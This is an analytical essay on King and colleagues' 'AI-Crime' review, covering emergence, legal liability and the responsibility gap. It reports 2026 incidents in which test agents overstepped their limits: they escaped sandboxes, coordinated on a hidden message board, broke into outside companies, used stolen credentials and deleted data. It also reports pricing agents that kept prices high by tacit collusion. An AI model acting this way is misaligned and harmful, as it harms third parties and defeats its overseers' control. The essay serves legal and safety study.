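# Thomas C. King and colleagues on four sources of AI crime: emergence, liability, monitoring and psychology

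## What did King and his colleagues ask, and how did they arrive at four factors?

AI-Crime is a term for criminal offences in which artificial intelligence plays an essential part. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, a review article by Thomas C. King, Nikita Aggarwal, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi of the Oxford Internet Institute, which appeared in *Science and Engineering Ethics* online in February 2019 and in print in 2020. At that time, most writing on the ethics of AI dealt with its lawful uses, and the research on AI and crime was scattered across law, computer science, psychology and robotics. King and his colleagues gathered this research to ask which threats from AI-Crime are both plausible and unique to it, and what solutions exist or people could devise.

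King and his colleagues had few real cases to work from. As evidence that AI-Crime was feasible, they offered two research experiments. In one, software tailored phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving away personal data) to each recipient. In the other, trading programs in a simulated market learned to mislead other traders. The article is an exercise in foresight, and its conclusions depend a good deal on how they defined the subject's scope and where they looked.

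### Drawing the boundaries

King and colleagues count as criminal any act or omission punishable under English criminal law. They chose English law to make their analysis concrete, and expected the analysis to carry over to other legal systems. Serious offences usually have two elements. The *actus reus* is the criminal act or omission, which must be voluntary. The *mens rea* is the guilty state of mind the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness.

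King and colleagues took their definition of artificial intelligence from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the founding document of the field. The project aimed to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved like that. King and colleagues stress the "if" because a machine can meet this standard without thinking, and they regard it as a fallacy to infer from intelligent behaviour that a machine thinks. They describe AI as a "reservoir of smart agency on tap", and an artificial agent as a program or robot that acts on its surroundings with some autonomy and can learn. These definitions allow them to discuss a program that misleads a market without first settling whether programs have minds, but they create a difficulty later because *mens rea* is about minds.

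The definition depends mainly on the word "essential", which King and his colleagues explain in a footnote. Transport is essential for travel between Paris and Rome, though not strictly necessary, because one could walk. In the same way, AI is essential to a crime if someone could conceivably have committed it without AI but probably would not have. AI need not be sufficient for the crime. The definition excludes AI that the police use to investigate or prevent crime.

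The test can be hard to apply because whether AI is essential depends on how one describes the crime. One of the article's main cases is the unmanned submarine that carries drugs. Smugglers were already using submarines without AI. King and colleagues report that prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, successfully brought over 500 cases against smugglers who used manned submarines between 2000 and 2016. An unmanned vessel can carry the same cargo without a crew for the police to arrest or question. AI may well be essential to smuggling drugs without a crew, but it is hardly essential to drug smuggling in general.

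### From search results to four factors

In October 2017 King and colleagues searched five databases: Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. A general search for AI and crime mostly turned up work on using AI to prevent crime or enforce the law. So they took the areas of crime from *Archbold*, the core handbook for criminal lawyers in the United Kingdom, and ran a separate search for each. Every query combined the area's name and synonyms with words for AI or robots and the word "ethics".

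Five areas returned usable results: commerce and finance, drugs, sexual offences, offences against the person (from harassment to murder), and theft and fraud (including forgery and impersonation). Nine returned nothing significant: money laundering, conspiracy, criminal damage, weapons offences, motoring offences, and offences against the state, public order, public morals and public justice.

Even the five areas yielded little. King and his colleagues took the first 50 Google Scholar results for each, and the other four databases together added only 40 hits, 21 of them on drugs and two on sexual offences. Requiring the word "ethics" may have kept out technical work on security. None of the fourteen headings names computer misuse, the most obvious offence when an AI system breaks into a network, although the article does mention AI-generated malware.

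They then applied three filters. An act had to be plausible, meaning it had happened or was likely to happen with existing technology. AI had to be essential to it, a condition they call uniqueness. Domestic law also had to treat it as a crime, which excluded war crimes and other international offences. King and colleagues went through the remaining articles passage by passage, noting the area of crime, the threat and any suggested solution. Afterwards they searched by hand for further papers that supported or contradicted their findings.

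Four general threats, or factors, came out of this work:

- Emergence is behaviour of a deployed agent, or a group of agents, that goes beyond what its design led people to expect.
- Liability is the concern that existing law may fail to hold anyone guilty, because the act and the guilty mind come apart or because the guilty mind is missing altogether.
- Monitoring covers the difficulty of detecting offences by fast and complex systems, of following them across platforms, and of tracing them to whoever is behind them.
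- Psychology is AI's influence on people's mental states where it facilitates or causes crime, whether by winning a victim's trust or by making an offence seem normal to a potential offender.

In describing their method, King and his colleagues do not explain how they sorted the threats under these four headings, and they report no check on whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way. Another team could have arrived at a different number of factors.

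King and colleagues' factors are meant to explain both what makes AI-Crime possible where earlier crime was not and why it is a distinct problem that deserves its own name. Emergence does both, because a trading program can arrive at a fraud that no person thought of, leaving a court with no obvious culprit. The other factors fit less well. A gap in liability law does not enable a program to do anything, though it may weaken deterrence for the people who deploy the program. Winning a victim's trust does make fraud possible, but swindlers did that long before computers, and AI mostly adds scale and low cost.

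The authors also use the factors to organise their answer to the second question. They group solutions by factor rather than by area of crime, reasoning that a partial remedy for a shared problem will help in several areas.

### What the table can bear

King and colleagues set out the relation between the areas and the factors in a table:

| Area of crime | Emergence | Liability | Monitoring | Psychology |
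|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and finance | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Drug offences | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Offences against the person | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Sexual offences | | | | ✓ |
| Theft, fraud and forgery | | | ✓ | |

Each of the nine ticks means that the literature King and his colleagues found discussed a factor in connection with an area of crime. The ticks don't measure how often such crimes happen or show that the factor causes them. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, written for the United Nations' crime and justice research institute, reports that there are no standard categories of AI crime and no standard ways of collecting data on it anywhere in the world. Its extent is therefore still unknown, and the available information comes from criminal cases, government press releases and the news.

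Some of the ticks have little evidence behind them. The tick for liability under offences against the person is based partly on a discussion of AI interrogators that might learn to torture, but King and colleagues acknowledge that only one paper in their material dealt with AI in interrogation. The tick for sexual offences is based largely on the worry that lifelike robots could normalise such offences. King and colleagues call that worry a speculation, which seems inconsistent with their filter for plausibility.

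The blank cells also need careful reading. King and colleagues warn in a footnote that a concern's absence from the literature does not mean it should be absent from the study of AI-Crime, and they name homicide and terrorism as subjects that the literature had neglected. This caveat does not explain why the psychology cell is blank for theft and fraud, because that concern was in the literature and is in their article. They describe bots that imitate people and gain their trust through friend requests, and conversational programs that build rapport with a victim to extract information. Their first example of a psychological effect is the capacity of artificial agents to gain trust, so by their own definition the cell should have a tick.

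The columns also describe different sorts of thing. Emergence is a property of machines, liability is a matter of law, monitoring is a task for enforcement, and psychology is something that happens to people. Adding up the ticks or ranking the factors by them therefore makes no sense, and a single case can easily fall under all four. In commerce the factors even depend on one another, which the ticks don't show. King and colleagues argue that collusion between pricing programs can emerge without anyone intending it, within very short decision times, and that this is why it raises problems of liability and monitoring.

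### Crimes with, against and by AI

Hayward and Maas (2021) proposed a widely cited alternative in *Artificial intelligence and crime*, a primer for criminologists. They call the review by King and colleagues a useful starting point, but they sort crimes by how criminals can use AI rather than by which law is broken.

In crimes with AI, criminals use the system as a tool, as when fraudsters clone a voice. Crimes against AI exploit weaknesses in the system itself. An attacker may corrupt the data it learns from, or put stickers on a road sign so that a self-driving car ignores the speed limit. In crimes by AI, the system acts as an intermediary. Hayward and Maas give the example of a shopping bot that a group of artists released on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet. The bot bought illegal drugs, and the Swiss police intervened.

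Both articles discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. King and colleagues treat the case as possible harassment, under offences against the person, and discuss whether the blame lies with the decision to release Tay or with the users. Hayward and Maas place it among crimes against AI, because the users poisoned the data Tay learned from. Both descriptions are accurate, though a prosecutor would probably find the first more useful and an engineer the second.

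Sorting crimes by AI's role usefully highlights attacks on AI systems, for which King and colleagues have no separate heading. But AI's effect on the mind of a potential offender fits none of the three categories, and Hayward and Maas mention it only in a footnote, as an indirect category that some people propose. The categories also don't explain why a crime is hard to prevent or punish, so the four factors are still useful. When Hayward and Maas discuss crimes by AI, they use the concepts of *actus reus*, *mens rea* and foreseeability, and cite King and colleagues among their sources.

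Hayward and Maas also find the 1955 definition of AI too narrow because it measures machines against humans, while many of the most powerful criminal and police uses of AI involve intelligence quite unlike our own. The criticism of the wording is fair, but it applies less to the review itself, whose examples include trading programs that act too fast for human supervisors to follow.

### How criminologists place the review

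In 2025 and 2026, criminologists who cite the review mostly treat it as a starting point. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls it seminal and credits it with introducing the term AI-Crime. Campedelli criticizes the wider literature, much of which portrays AI as a tool with humans in charge, and adds that this work concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, rather than on the newer generative agents that can plan and communicate.

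Tong's *The New Actor* (2025) omits King and colleagues' review from its table of key sources. The table includes Hayward and Maas, from whom Tong borrows the phrase "crime with AI". Maras also sorts crimes by the machine's role, adapting an older typology of cybercrime: crimes against, using, in and by the machine. Maras still describes the last category as an anticipated development.

King and colleagues begin by asking whether a human, an artificial agent or both commit the crime, and one of their four factors, emergence, concerns agents that do what nobody told them to do. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, place the review among early attempts to map foreseeable threats, but they are only half right to cite it as an example of criminology that treats AI as a tool of human offenders. King and colleagues do leave responsibility with humans. In *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an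 Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, Floridi (2019) wrote that the legal burden must remain with the people who design, develop and deploy the technology.

Lemieux and Abouzeid have another reason to avoid the word "crime". They examined incidents between May and September 2026 in which AI agents under training or evaluation reached the systems of outside organisations. They call the agents deviant because "criminal" implies an intent that the systems do not have. Intent also poses a problem for the older definition of AI-Crime. If the term means conduct punishable under English law, and market manipulation requires an intention to deceive, then when a program learns by itself to deceive a market, neither the program nor anyone else has committed that offence. King and colleagues concede that agents may perform criminal acts without meeting the conditions of criminal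 liability, but they still call these cases AI-Crime. The term fits such cases only in a looser sense, as acts that would be crimes if a person did them with the required state of mind.

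## Can an artificial agent commit an offence that nobody planned?

King and colleagues' argument from emergence starts with the fact that designers give learning programs a goal and leave the means open, which is often the reason for using such programs. They mention a swarm of robots that evolved ways of gathering waste into clusters from a few simple rules. This openness becomes a problem when a program finds a means, such as deceiving a market, that would be an offence if a person used it.

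An offence that nobody planned can arise in two ways. A single agent may learn a forbidden strategy because it brings better results, or several agents may together produce a harmful pattern although none does anything remarkable alone. King and colleagues' definition of emergence covers both, but the evidence for each is quite different.

### A false order that pays

For the single agent, King and colleagues rely on a simulation of spoofing, which means placing market orders one does not intend to execute, to mislead other traders. A spoofer who wants to buy at a low price places a large sell order. Other traders take it as a sign that supply is growing, so the price falls, and the spoofer cancels the order and buys. According to King and colleagues, the simulated trader explored the actions open to it, happened to place false orders, and repeated them because they were profitable.

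Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program keeps a score for each kind of order, starting at zero. It usually places the order with the highest score, but occasionally tries another at random. After each order, it moves that order's score halfway towards the profit made. An honest order earns 2, so its score rises to 1 and can never go above 2. Then a random false order earns 10, and its score jumps to 5. The program now usually places false orders, and two more successes raise their score to 7.5 and then 8.75. Nothing in this calculation represents deceit. If every false order led to a fine of 12, and the program counted the fine as a loss, the first false order would earn −2 and its score would drop to −1, so the program would go back to honest orders.

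The experiment itself worked differently. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled a trader moving through a small grid in which each cell stands for a level of investment growth and an obstacle stands for a shortage of trading partners. The trader can choose between four honest moves, four manipulative ones and doing nothing, and a manipulative move can shift the obstacle. They then computed the best moves for every cell by value iteration, using rewards and consequences known in advance. Spoofing was among the best moves in most cells. From one cell, it led to the target in two steps, while an honest trader needed four.

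The researchers had included spoofing among the agent's possible actions, and value iteration involves no trial and error, so the agent did not discover spoofing by chance. They also explain that they chose these grids partly because manipulation might not have been optimal in more complex ones. The model contains a single trader in a fixed environment, although King and colleagues, in defining emergence, cite it as a case of an agent colluding with others.

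The work by Martínez-Miranda and his colleagues shows only that a program that maximises profit will spoof if spoofing is available, profitable and unpunished. When they raised the penalty for manipulative moves far enough, only honest moves were optimal. But even when a manipulative move had only a 10% chance of shifting the obstacle, it was still among the best choices in some cells. In a separate simulation with stock index prices over periods of 92 days, spoofing earned 7.68% on average, against 6.85% for honest trading and 5.83% for buying and holding. The gap between spoofing and honest trading is small compared with the standard deviation of their results, which was about six percentage points for both.

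### Prices that nobody agreed on

King and colleagues take their argument about harm that arises between agents from the competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. Two sellers might, for example, share 100 buyers and pay 6 for each unit. At a price of 10, each sells 50 units and earns 200. A seller who cuts the price to 9 while the rival is slow to react wins all 100 buyers and earns 300. But if the rival's program matches the cut at once, the buyers stay evenly divided and the seller earns only 150. If both programs can predict this, neither cuts its price. Matching a competitor's price is normal in an efficient market, but here it keeps the price high without any agreement.

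The example explains why two sellers would stay at 10, but not how they got there. Ezrachi and Stucke answered that algorithms can learn to collude by trial and error. The best-known support for this came in 2020 from a simulation by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple learning programs arrived at prices above the competitive level and punished each other's price cuts. Sceptics replied that firms would hardly use such programs, because they need long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

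Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or of the competitor being a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

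The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended above the competitive level with both. Prices were higher when the instructions merely repeated the aim of long-run profit than when they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given the first instructions still answered correctly 20 times out of 20 when asked about the effect of a lower price, so a slight change of emphasis was enough to raise what buyers paid. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly.

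The researchers also looked for the cause of the high prices. The agents wrote plans for the next round, and some of these plans warned against a price war. When the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's plan with such a warning, prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Replacing it with a plan to undercut the competitor lowered prices by about as much. Fear of a price war, or at least text that expresses it, is therefore one cause of the high prices, but the size of the effect suggests there are others.

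Collusion is not inevitable. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a more advanced kind of learning program and found that it could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. But the programs learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations.

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, describes work by Dou and colleagues on simulated financial speculators that learn from rewards. These programs came to react too weakly to their information, which kept their joint profits high and made prices less informative. In some cases the threat of punishment sustained this pattern. In others the programs shared the same learning biases, which the survey calls "artificial stupidity", and this happened even in efficient markets. Programs that make the same mistake can hurt other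 traders as much as a cartel would, but it is hard to describe them as colluding.

### The intrusions of 2026

All these experiments took place in artificial markets, but in July 2026 evidence came from real systems. Agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI had therefore told the agents to attack something, and it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. But it had confined them to sandboxes (isolated virtual computers without internet access) and intended agents on different tasks to work separately. Nobody told them to break out, contact each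 other or enter another company's systems.

The case contains both forms of emergence. During a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have made the later intrusion more likely. This is much closer than the spoofing experiment to the rewarded bad habit that King and colleagues describe. The intrusion itself, however, was not rewarded. Most agents already had the flag, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so days of further hacking did not improve their scores.

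The agents also influenced each other. They turned an internal software service into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. Lemieux and Abouzeid, citing an investigation by Greenblatt and colleagues, report that about 1,200 agents used the board, about 700 took part in the attack, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. One agent held back because its task did not cover harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. Some agents, however, read the board, called the activity unethical and refused to join.

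Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September, none of which involved cooperation between agents. In each, the company had asked Claude to break into a fictional target and find a flag. In its July report, Anthropic describes the exercise as open-ended, with no prescribed method. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude was also not told which systems it was allowed to attack.

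The results differed in seriousness:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. In most reruns from points in the same record it carried on.
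- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

People had ordered an attack in all four cases, but nobody had chosen these victims. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. It took back part of this after researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The company now speaks of biased reasoning and of recklessness, meaning a tendency to pursue a task even when this could do harm. Criminal courts use "recklessness" for a person's state of mind, and Anthropic's finding does not establish that a model has one.

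### Deviant, unlawful or criminal?

Campedelli separates three levels of harmful machine behaviour. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, whether or not it breaks a rule. Campedelli's example is two agents that collude to distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal. Unlawful behaviour violates a formal rule, for example on privacy or intellectual property. Criminal behaviour is unlawful behaviour that criminal law forbids and punishes, and Campedelli's examples include unauthorised intrusion into computer systems.

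By this standard, the pricing experiments are weaker evidence of AI-Crime than King and colleagues suggest. King and colleagues treat price fixing as a cartel offence, but the agents in these experiments made no agreement, and high prices alone are not a crime. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant involved could have acted in good faith. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

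The intrusions are more serious, since breaking into someone's computer system is a standard example of criminal conduct. But Campedelli's third level does not cover anyone's state of mind. An artificial agent can carry out the forbidden act without anyone having planned it, but the act alone is not enough where the offence also requires a guilty mind.

### Was the behaviour unexpected?

King and colleagues' definition of emergence also requires that the behaviour go beyond what people expected, and this condition is harder to meet than it looks. The spoofing experiment fails it because the researchers supplied the false orders themselves. Pricing agents met it at first, but several years of published experiments have shown that they may keep prices high, so a large firm can hardly be surprised when they do.

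The intrusions fall somewhere in between. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers have known for a decade about agents finding unintended ways to collect rewards. In late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen another model get out of its sandbox and post to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention tests from as early as March in which agents given ordinary data-retrieval tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses when normal retrieval failed.

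Anthropic does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure, because its earlier safety documents had described milder forms of the behaviour. One model had searched for user credentials, and another had rationalised price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical. But Anthropic's checks before release had not led it to expect anything this severe, and it had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the limits set.

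The developers could probably have expected this kind of behaviour, but not the particular targets or the scale. King and colleagues' definition of emergence does not distinguish between the general pattern and such details. If any surprising detail is enough, almost every act of a learning agent is emergent, but if the general pattern has to be new, very little will qualify once researchers have published enough tests. The second reading is more useful because it makes emergence depend on what developers knew, so they cannot claim to be surprised by a familiar failure.

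### Limits, built-in rules and rehearsals

King and colleagues review several remedies for emergence. The simplest is to limit autonomy. They cite Germany, which created special zones for testing self-driving cars below a certain level of autonomy. OpenAI's sandboxes also limited what agents could do, but they failed because the agents found flaws in them.

Simulation before release is meant to reveal bad behaviour early. In one proposal, regulators would test new trading programs in a simulated market before allowing them into the real one. King and colleagues accept that simulations of such chaotic systems predict specific events poorly, but they can still reveal that a certain kind of event is possible. Tests can also cause harm themselves, as the agents did in the incidents of 2026, so they protect outsiders only if they are properly sealed off.

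The most ambitious remedy is to build the law into the agent through a compliance layer, which would compare the agent's plans with formal versions of legal rules and remove any plan that breaks them. Where several agents could cause harm together, a shared layer would adjust each agent's plans. This might work for a rule such as a ban on trading a certain stock. It is harder to see how it would have stopped the agent that accepted "GO" as permission, since a system cannot apply a rule against unauthorised access if it cannot identify who may authorise that access.

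King and colleagues also report an objection from the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, which would apply even if the technology worked perfectly. Under ordinary law, people can break a rule and then argue in court that it did not apply to them. Code that makes the act impossible removes this opportunity. A compliance layer that blocked every large order a trader was likely to cancel would stop spoofers, but it would also stop honest traders who often change their minds, without giving them a hearing in which to explain themselves. A fine, like the one that made spoofing unprofitable in Martínez-Miranda and colleagues' model, at least leaves the trader free to act and to contest the penalty afterwards.

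## If nobody intended the crime, who can be held guilty?

Usually the same person commits the criminal act and has the guilty mind. If an artificial agent carries out the act, a court may have a victim and a forbidden act but nobody to convict. Liability, the second factor in the review, concerns this problem.

### How the guilty mind goes missing

If a program places a false order, a prosecutor may first have to show that the act was voluntary, but people disagree about whether a program can do anything voluntarily. King and colleagues quote Freitas and colleagues, who find no consensus on what voluntariness means.

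Even if a court accepts that a program can perform the criminal act, many offences also require intention. McAllister, who wrote about AI interrogators that might torture, argues that robots can "splinter" a crime, so that a human has the guilty mind while the robot commits the act. This is easier to resolve than a case where nobody intended the crime, because courts have long convicted people who get others to commit crimes for them.

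Offences that require only knowledge are harder. A learning program may be so complex that its designer, developer and user all fail to predict what it will do, and then no human has the guilty mind. In written evidence to a House of Lords committee, Williams pointed out that this gives people a reason not to learn about their system, because the less they know, the more easily they can deny liability.

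According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, American prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that a defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts that made an act unlawful. This doctrine, called wilful blindness, would not cover a firm that never thought to check.

Legislators could also drop the requirement of a guilty mind and impose strict liability. King and colleagues note that product liability increasingly works this way, but product liability belongs to civil law, where the usual result is compensation. Williams objects that criminal law is entitled to censure people because of their intent or knowledge, and that the difficulty of proving these is no reason to abandon the requirement. Legislators could compromise by requiring a lower degree of fault, but King and colleagues, citing McAllister, warn that the punishment for a serious offence may then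 be too light for the victim and still too harsh for a defendant who was barely at fault. They consider it too light because the victim would not receive adequate compensation. But victims can win compensation in a civil court without a conviction, so this objection is weaker than the one about harshness to the defendant.

### One spoofing program, four models of liability

King and colleagues take four models of liability from the literature, mainly from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy. To see how the models differ, suppose a firm tells a trading program to maximise profit, and the program learns to spoof without anyone suggesting it.

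Direct liability means convicting the program itself. Its supporters borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that, for practical purposes, we can treat any agent as if it had mental states. One could then say that the program intended to cancel its orders, since it regularly did so. King and colleagues reply that the program is not a legal person and attaches no meaning to its orders. Courts do attribute employees' states of mind to corporations, which have no minds of their own, but corporations are legal persons. King and colleagues also cite Hildebrandt, who argues that punishment becomes mere discipline when a defendant cannot contest the charge in court.

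King and colleagues would not hold the machine solely liable, mainly because doing so would relieve the people behind it of responsibility and weaken deterrence. The firm in the example could delete the program, keep the profit and train another.

Under the doctrine of perpetration by another, courts treat the program as an instrument and convict whoever used it. This works well if a trader deployed the program to spoof, but here nobody did. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed that designers build agents to refuse criminal orders unless the deployer overrides the refusal, because an override would reveal the deployer's intent. That would not help either, since the program never received a criminal order.

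Command responsibility applies to military officers who knew, or should have known, about crimes by their forces and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them. By analogy, it would suit the head of a trading desk who saw the program cancel thousands of large orders and did nothing. But the doctrine depends on a chain of command like that of an army or police force, so legislators would have to extend it to trading firms. King and colleagues say the doctrine uses knowledge as its standard and may even be seen as an instance of perpetration by another. Neither description fits well, because an officer who should have known may have known nothing, and failing to stop a crime is different from using someone to commit it.

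The broadest basis for liability is natural and probable consequence, which makes a developer or user liable if the harm was a natural and probable result of their conduct and they were reckless or negligent about the risk. King and colleagues think it suits market manipulation that emerges without anyone planning it. After the experiment by Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, a firm that lets its program profit from spoofing can hardly claim that the result was improbable.

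Even so, the firm's carelessness would not prove market manipulation, which requires an intention to deceive. Legislators would have to create a separate offence of carelessly releasing such a program and decide how much care is enough. Prosecutors would also have to find the careless person. Williams notes that it may be unclear which programmer wrote a particular line, or whether the fault lies in the original code or in what the program learned later.

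American cases suggest that earlier warnings matter a great deal. According to Just Security, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire involving a Pinto's fuel tank, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver, not the company or its engineers. But a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder and involuntary manslaughter after she ignored repeated warnings about two large dogs, which had been involved in about 30 incidents before they killed a neighbour. California's highest court later held that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering another person's life, but no intent to harm. A developer that has already seen its agents break into other people's systems is in a position more like Knoller's, though most hacking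 offences require more than awareness of a risk.

### When the people do not know

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reverses the usual roles, so that the program plans the crime and people unwittingly carry it out. In its example, someone tells an AI agent to make lots of money. The agent hires workers through online platforms to set up a company and organise meetings, and within weeks it is running an illegal pyramid scheme. Each worker may see only a harmless task.

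English law calls such a helper an innocent agent. Krook describes an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. The doctrine moves guilt from the unwitting helper to whoever planned the crime, but in the pyramid scheme the planner is a program, which cannot be guilty.

Krook concludes that the user, the agent and the developer all escape liability, and that the workers are liable only if they knew. This conclusion is too hasty, because the analysis asks only whether the user and the developer intended the crime, and some offences require only recklessness. Krook's proposed reforms do cover recklessness. They would also impose strict liability on users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and on developers where there is public harm or a systemic risk. Strict liability is hardest to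 justify for the workers, who know the least about the plan.

The law is also less helpful to prosecutors than Krook suggests when a user orders one crime and the agent commits a worse one of the same kind. Krook relies on a 1985 decision under which it was enough that the defendant foresaw the worse crime as possible. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Jogee* in 2016 and now treats foresight only as evidence of intention.

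### Is there really a responsibility gap?

Philosophers call the general problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The gap arises when a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. As Krook summarises the argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee or control what a learning machine will do. On this argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

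Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame programmers who had warned that it might choose the wrong target, or a commander whose orders did not determine its choice. Punishing the weapon is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is unethical because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

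John Danaher described a narrower "retribution gap" in 2016. After a serious harm, people want to punish someone who deserves it, and compensation does not satisfy this wish. If a robot cannot deserve punishment and no human does either, the public may turn on a scapegoat.

In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the debate had run several problems together, and distinguished four gaps:

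- In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame for a harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot understand or explain to others what they did with the help of a system.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use systems are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or not able or motivated to fulfil it.

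Convicting someone at the trading firm would close the first gap at most. The engineers might still be unable to explain why their program spoofs, so they might be no better at preventing it.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a gap, or that it matters much. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility is a flexible practice that takes several forms and can be adapted to new technologies. Peter Königs objected in 2022 that defenders of the gap have not made clear when it occurs or why it would be so bad. The case against the gap is strongest where people knowingly take a risk. Someone who releases an unpredictable program into a market is to blame for taking that risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular false order. On this view, Matthias expects too much foresight, since we blame drunk drivers whether or not they could have foreseen which pedestrian they would hit.

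This reply is convincing when developers were reckless. It does not cover cases where people took reasonable care and the machine still did something terrible. It also does not show that someone who is to blame for a risk is guilty of an offence that requires intention.

King and colleagues draw on the "problem of many hands", which arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who should answer for it. If an AI interrogator tortured someone, those who might be held responsible would include the people who commissioned and operated it, its developers, and the lawmakers who allowed its use. King and colleagues do not cite Matthias or Sparrow, and they cite Danaher only for an article on sex robots. Their decision to leave out war crimes may explain why they don't cite Sparrow, but it does not explain why they don't cite Matthias.

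For cases like this, King and colleagues turn to "faultless responsibility", which Floridi developed in 2016. Harmless actions by many people and programs may together add up to a wrong. Floridi proposes to hold everyone who made a difference to the outcome responsible by default, whatever they intended. Matthias worries that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, and Floridi answers by removing the condition of fault. This gives everyone in the chain a reason to prevent harm, and it is a sensible basis for making them pay for repairs. It is a much less suitable basis for imprisoning them, because Williams's objection, which King and colleagues report without answering, applies again. Danaher's gap also remains, since people who were not at fault do not deserve retribution.

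### Hacking law after the intrusions of 2026

The intrusions of 2026 raised these questions in practice. The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), explains that one of the Act's central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be prepared to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised.

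The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on the OpenAI incident would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But that replacement adds a human who decided to break in, which the incident lacked. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not bring a charge under the present Act. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a further one would at least be "knowing". This is a good argument that companies know the risk, but it is less convincing as proof that they knew of, let alone intended, access to a particular victim's computer.

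Prosecutors also cannot simply charge the agent. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in a civil dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Act. This agrees with King and colleagues' rejection of direct liability, but it leaves open which person that is. Perplexity's users had at least sent its agent to Amazon's site, while nobody sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face.

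Cohen and colleagues think a provision on recklessness might offer a way round the problem. They suggest that a company could be liable if it switched off safeguards and tested a capable hacking agent with even a restricted connection to outside networks. But the provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage, so the access itself must still be intentional.

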